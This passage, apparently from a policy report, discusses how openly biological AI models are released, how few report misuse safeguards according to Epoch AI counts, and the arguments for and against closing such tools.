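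Epoch AI's count, the newest, covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024. Its researchers searched academic databases and used language models to narrow down roughly 34,000 candidate papers and extract details. People checked 72 notable models and every entry that reported a safeguard.

About 58% of the developers published the code for running the model, 46% the training data and 23% the weights. About 45 models (3.8%) were available only through an API. Closed tools are therefore unusual in this field, and an assessor looking for a substitute has about 275 models with open weights to consider.

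Safeguards are much rarer. Epoch AI found them for 3.2% of the models, but that figure includes leading general language models, 95% of which have some. Among the other models the share was 1.4%, which works out to about 17 models. Apparently only one of these filtered users' requests or the model's outputs. The rest relied mostly on changes to the model after training or on leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data. Apart from the leading language models, only about 12 models had a documented risk assessment before release.

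The true shares of models with safeguards are probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI counted a model as having no safeguard if its paper didn't mention one, and its researchers could not obtain 165 of the papers without buying them. They also had little information about drug companies' internal models, where data are private and access is strict. Epoch AI did not test whether the reported safeguards work.

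The share of models with safeguards seems to have barely changed in a year. Villalobos and Atanasov, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, found safeguards for fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 3% of 375 tools, which may be a version of the same count. The comparison is loose because the earlier data favoured leading models and counted a risk evaluation as a safeguard. Neither count is evidence that a typical developer weighs misuse before choosing how to release a model.

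### What open release has produced

Openly released tools have clear benefits, but it is harder to show how much of the benefit comes from their openness. AlphaFold 2 is the usual example. Rivera reports that about a million computed protein structures are now available alongside the 230,000 or more that laboratories have deposited in the Protein Data Bank over 40 years. Google DeepMind could have kept AlphaFold 2's weights private and still given away the predictions, so these structures support publishing a model's outputs but are little evidence on whether to publish its weights.

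The number of models researchers have built on an open model is better evidence. Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models it examined, about one in five, were fine-tuned versions of an existing model. ESM-2, developed by Rives's team at Meta, was the most common starting point, with 58 fine-tuned versions. ProtBERT had 15, and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 had seven each. To fine-tune these models, researchers needed either the weights or a host willing to do it for them.

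But some of the 58 descendants would have been built even if Meta had kept ESM-2 closed, because their teams would have started from ProtBERT instead. Models also attract follow-up work because they are good, so a poor open model would have had few descendants. The count understates the value of AlphaFold 2, which scientists mostly use without modifying it. It also leaves out models trained on another model's predictions. Biohub trained ESMFold2 partly on the public database of AlphaFold predictions, and Biohub says the result matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks. Google DeepMind's openness with AlphaFold 2 therefore helped Biohub build a free competitor to AlphaFold 3.

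Academics gained access to AlphaFold 3's weights in November 2024 while the model itself stayed the same, but the effect of that change would be hard to isolate because Boltz-1 came out the same month with fewer restrictions. If research on how drugs bind proteins sped up afterwards, either release could be the cause. A better design would compare proteins that had no measured structure before the AlphaFold database appeared with similar proteins that already had one. If predictions caused new research, papers on the proteins without a measured structure should have increased more. Researchers could still have turned to those proteins for other reasons, so a study would need evidence that the two groups were following the same trend beforehand.

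Studies of how people use open models would measure only the benefits, because scientists publish what they achieve with a model while people who misuse one hide it. Many published papers and no known attacks therefore don't show that openness is safe, especially for the few models that could help someone cause a rare and very damaging event.

### The arguments for and against closing

The main argument for closing a tool is that the developer can reverse the decision, which it can't do after an open release. Zakaria adds that many biological tools need so little computing that hardware controls often miss them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* claims that managed access can reduce the risk while keeping the benefits. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a RAND study from August lists protecting biological tools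 and datasets as one of nine measures, along with limiting access to weapon materials, so RAND treats closure as one barrier among several.

According to Rivera, many protein designers reply that the risks are small and poorly defined. They have instead offered voluntary commitments, which 186 people had signed by April 2025. Rosetta Commons (2025), the community behind a long-established set of protein design programs, says that tools that are easy to distribute and need no special training could help cure diseases and tackle pollution. It also accepts that someone could threaten public health with them, by accident or on purpose.

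Much of the disagreement is about how long laboratory work will remain a barrier. If 1% of designs work, a person has to make and test about 300 for a 95% chance of at least one success. At 36%, the lowest rate Biohub reported for its small binders, seven are enough. A protein that binds a drug target is very different from a weapon, and Biohub chose its own targets, but the designers' point that most designs fail gets weaker as the tools improve. That is a stronger argument for checking DNA orders, which covers designs from every tool, than for closing any particular tool.

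Another objection is that closing tools concentrates power in the companies that host them. Supporters of managed access reply that a public platform or a funder could do the vetting instead. That would help, but a laboratory in Nairobi would still depend on the platform, whereas it could keep a downloaded model even if a government changed its policy or a company changed its prices.

Closed release also hides a model's flaws, and giving evaluators access only partly solves this if the company chooses the evaluators. With an open release, though, the developer can't fix the copies people already have, even if outsiders find a way around the model's safeguards and report it.

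The most practical objection is that closure stops working once an equivalent is public. Supporters can reply that a delay is worthwhile if someone uses it. For example, a developer could give companies that screen DNA orders six months of private access to a new design model so that they can update their software before its wider release. Google DeepMind's six-month delay in releasing AlphaFold 3's code had no such purpose. A dangerous capability may also stay exclusive for longer than a commercial one. Several groups rebuilt AlphaFold 3 because drug companies wanted it and the training data were free, but few companies would pay to copy a model that predicts how a virus becomes more transmissible. An academic group could still publish such a model, so a developer should check for equivalents at least once a year and lift any restriction that no longer stops anybody.
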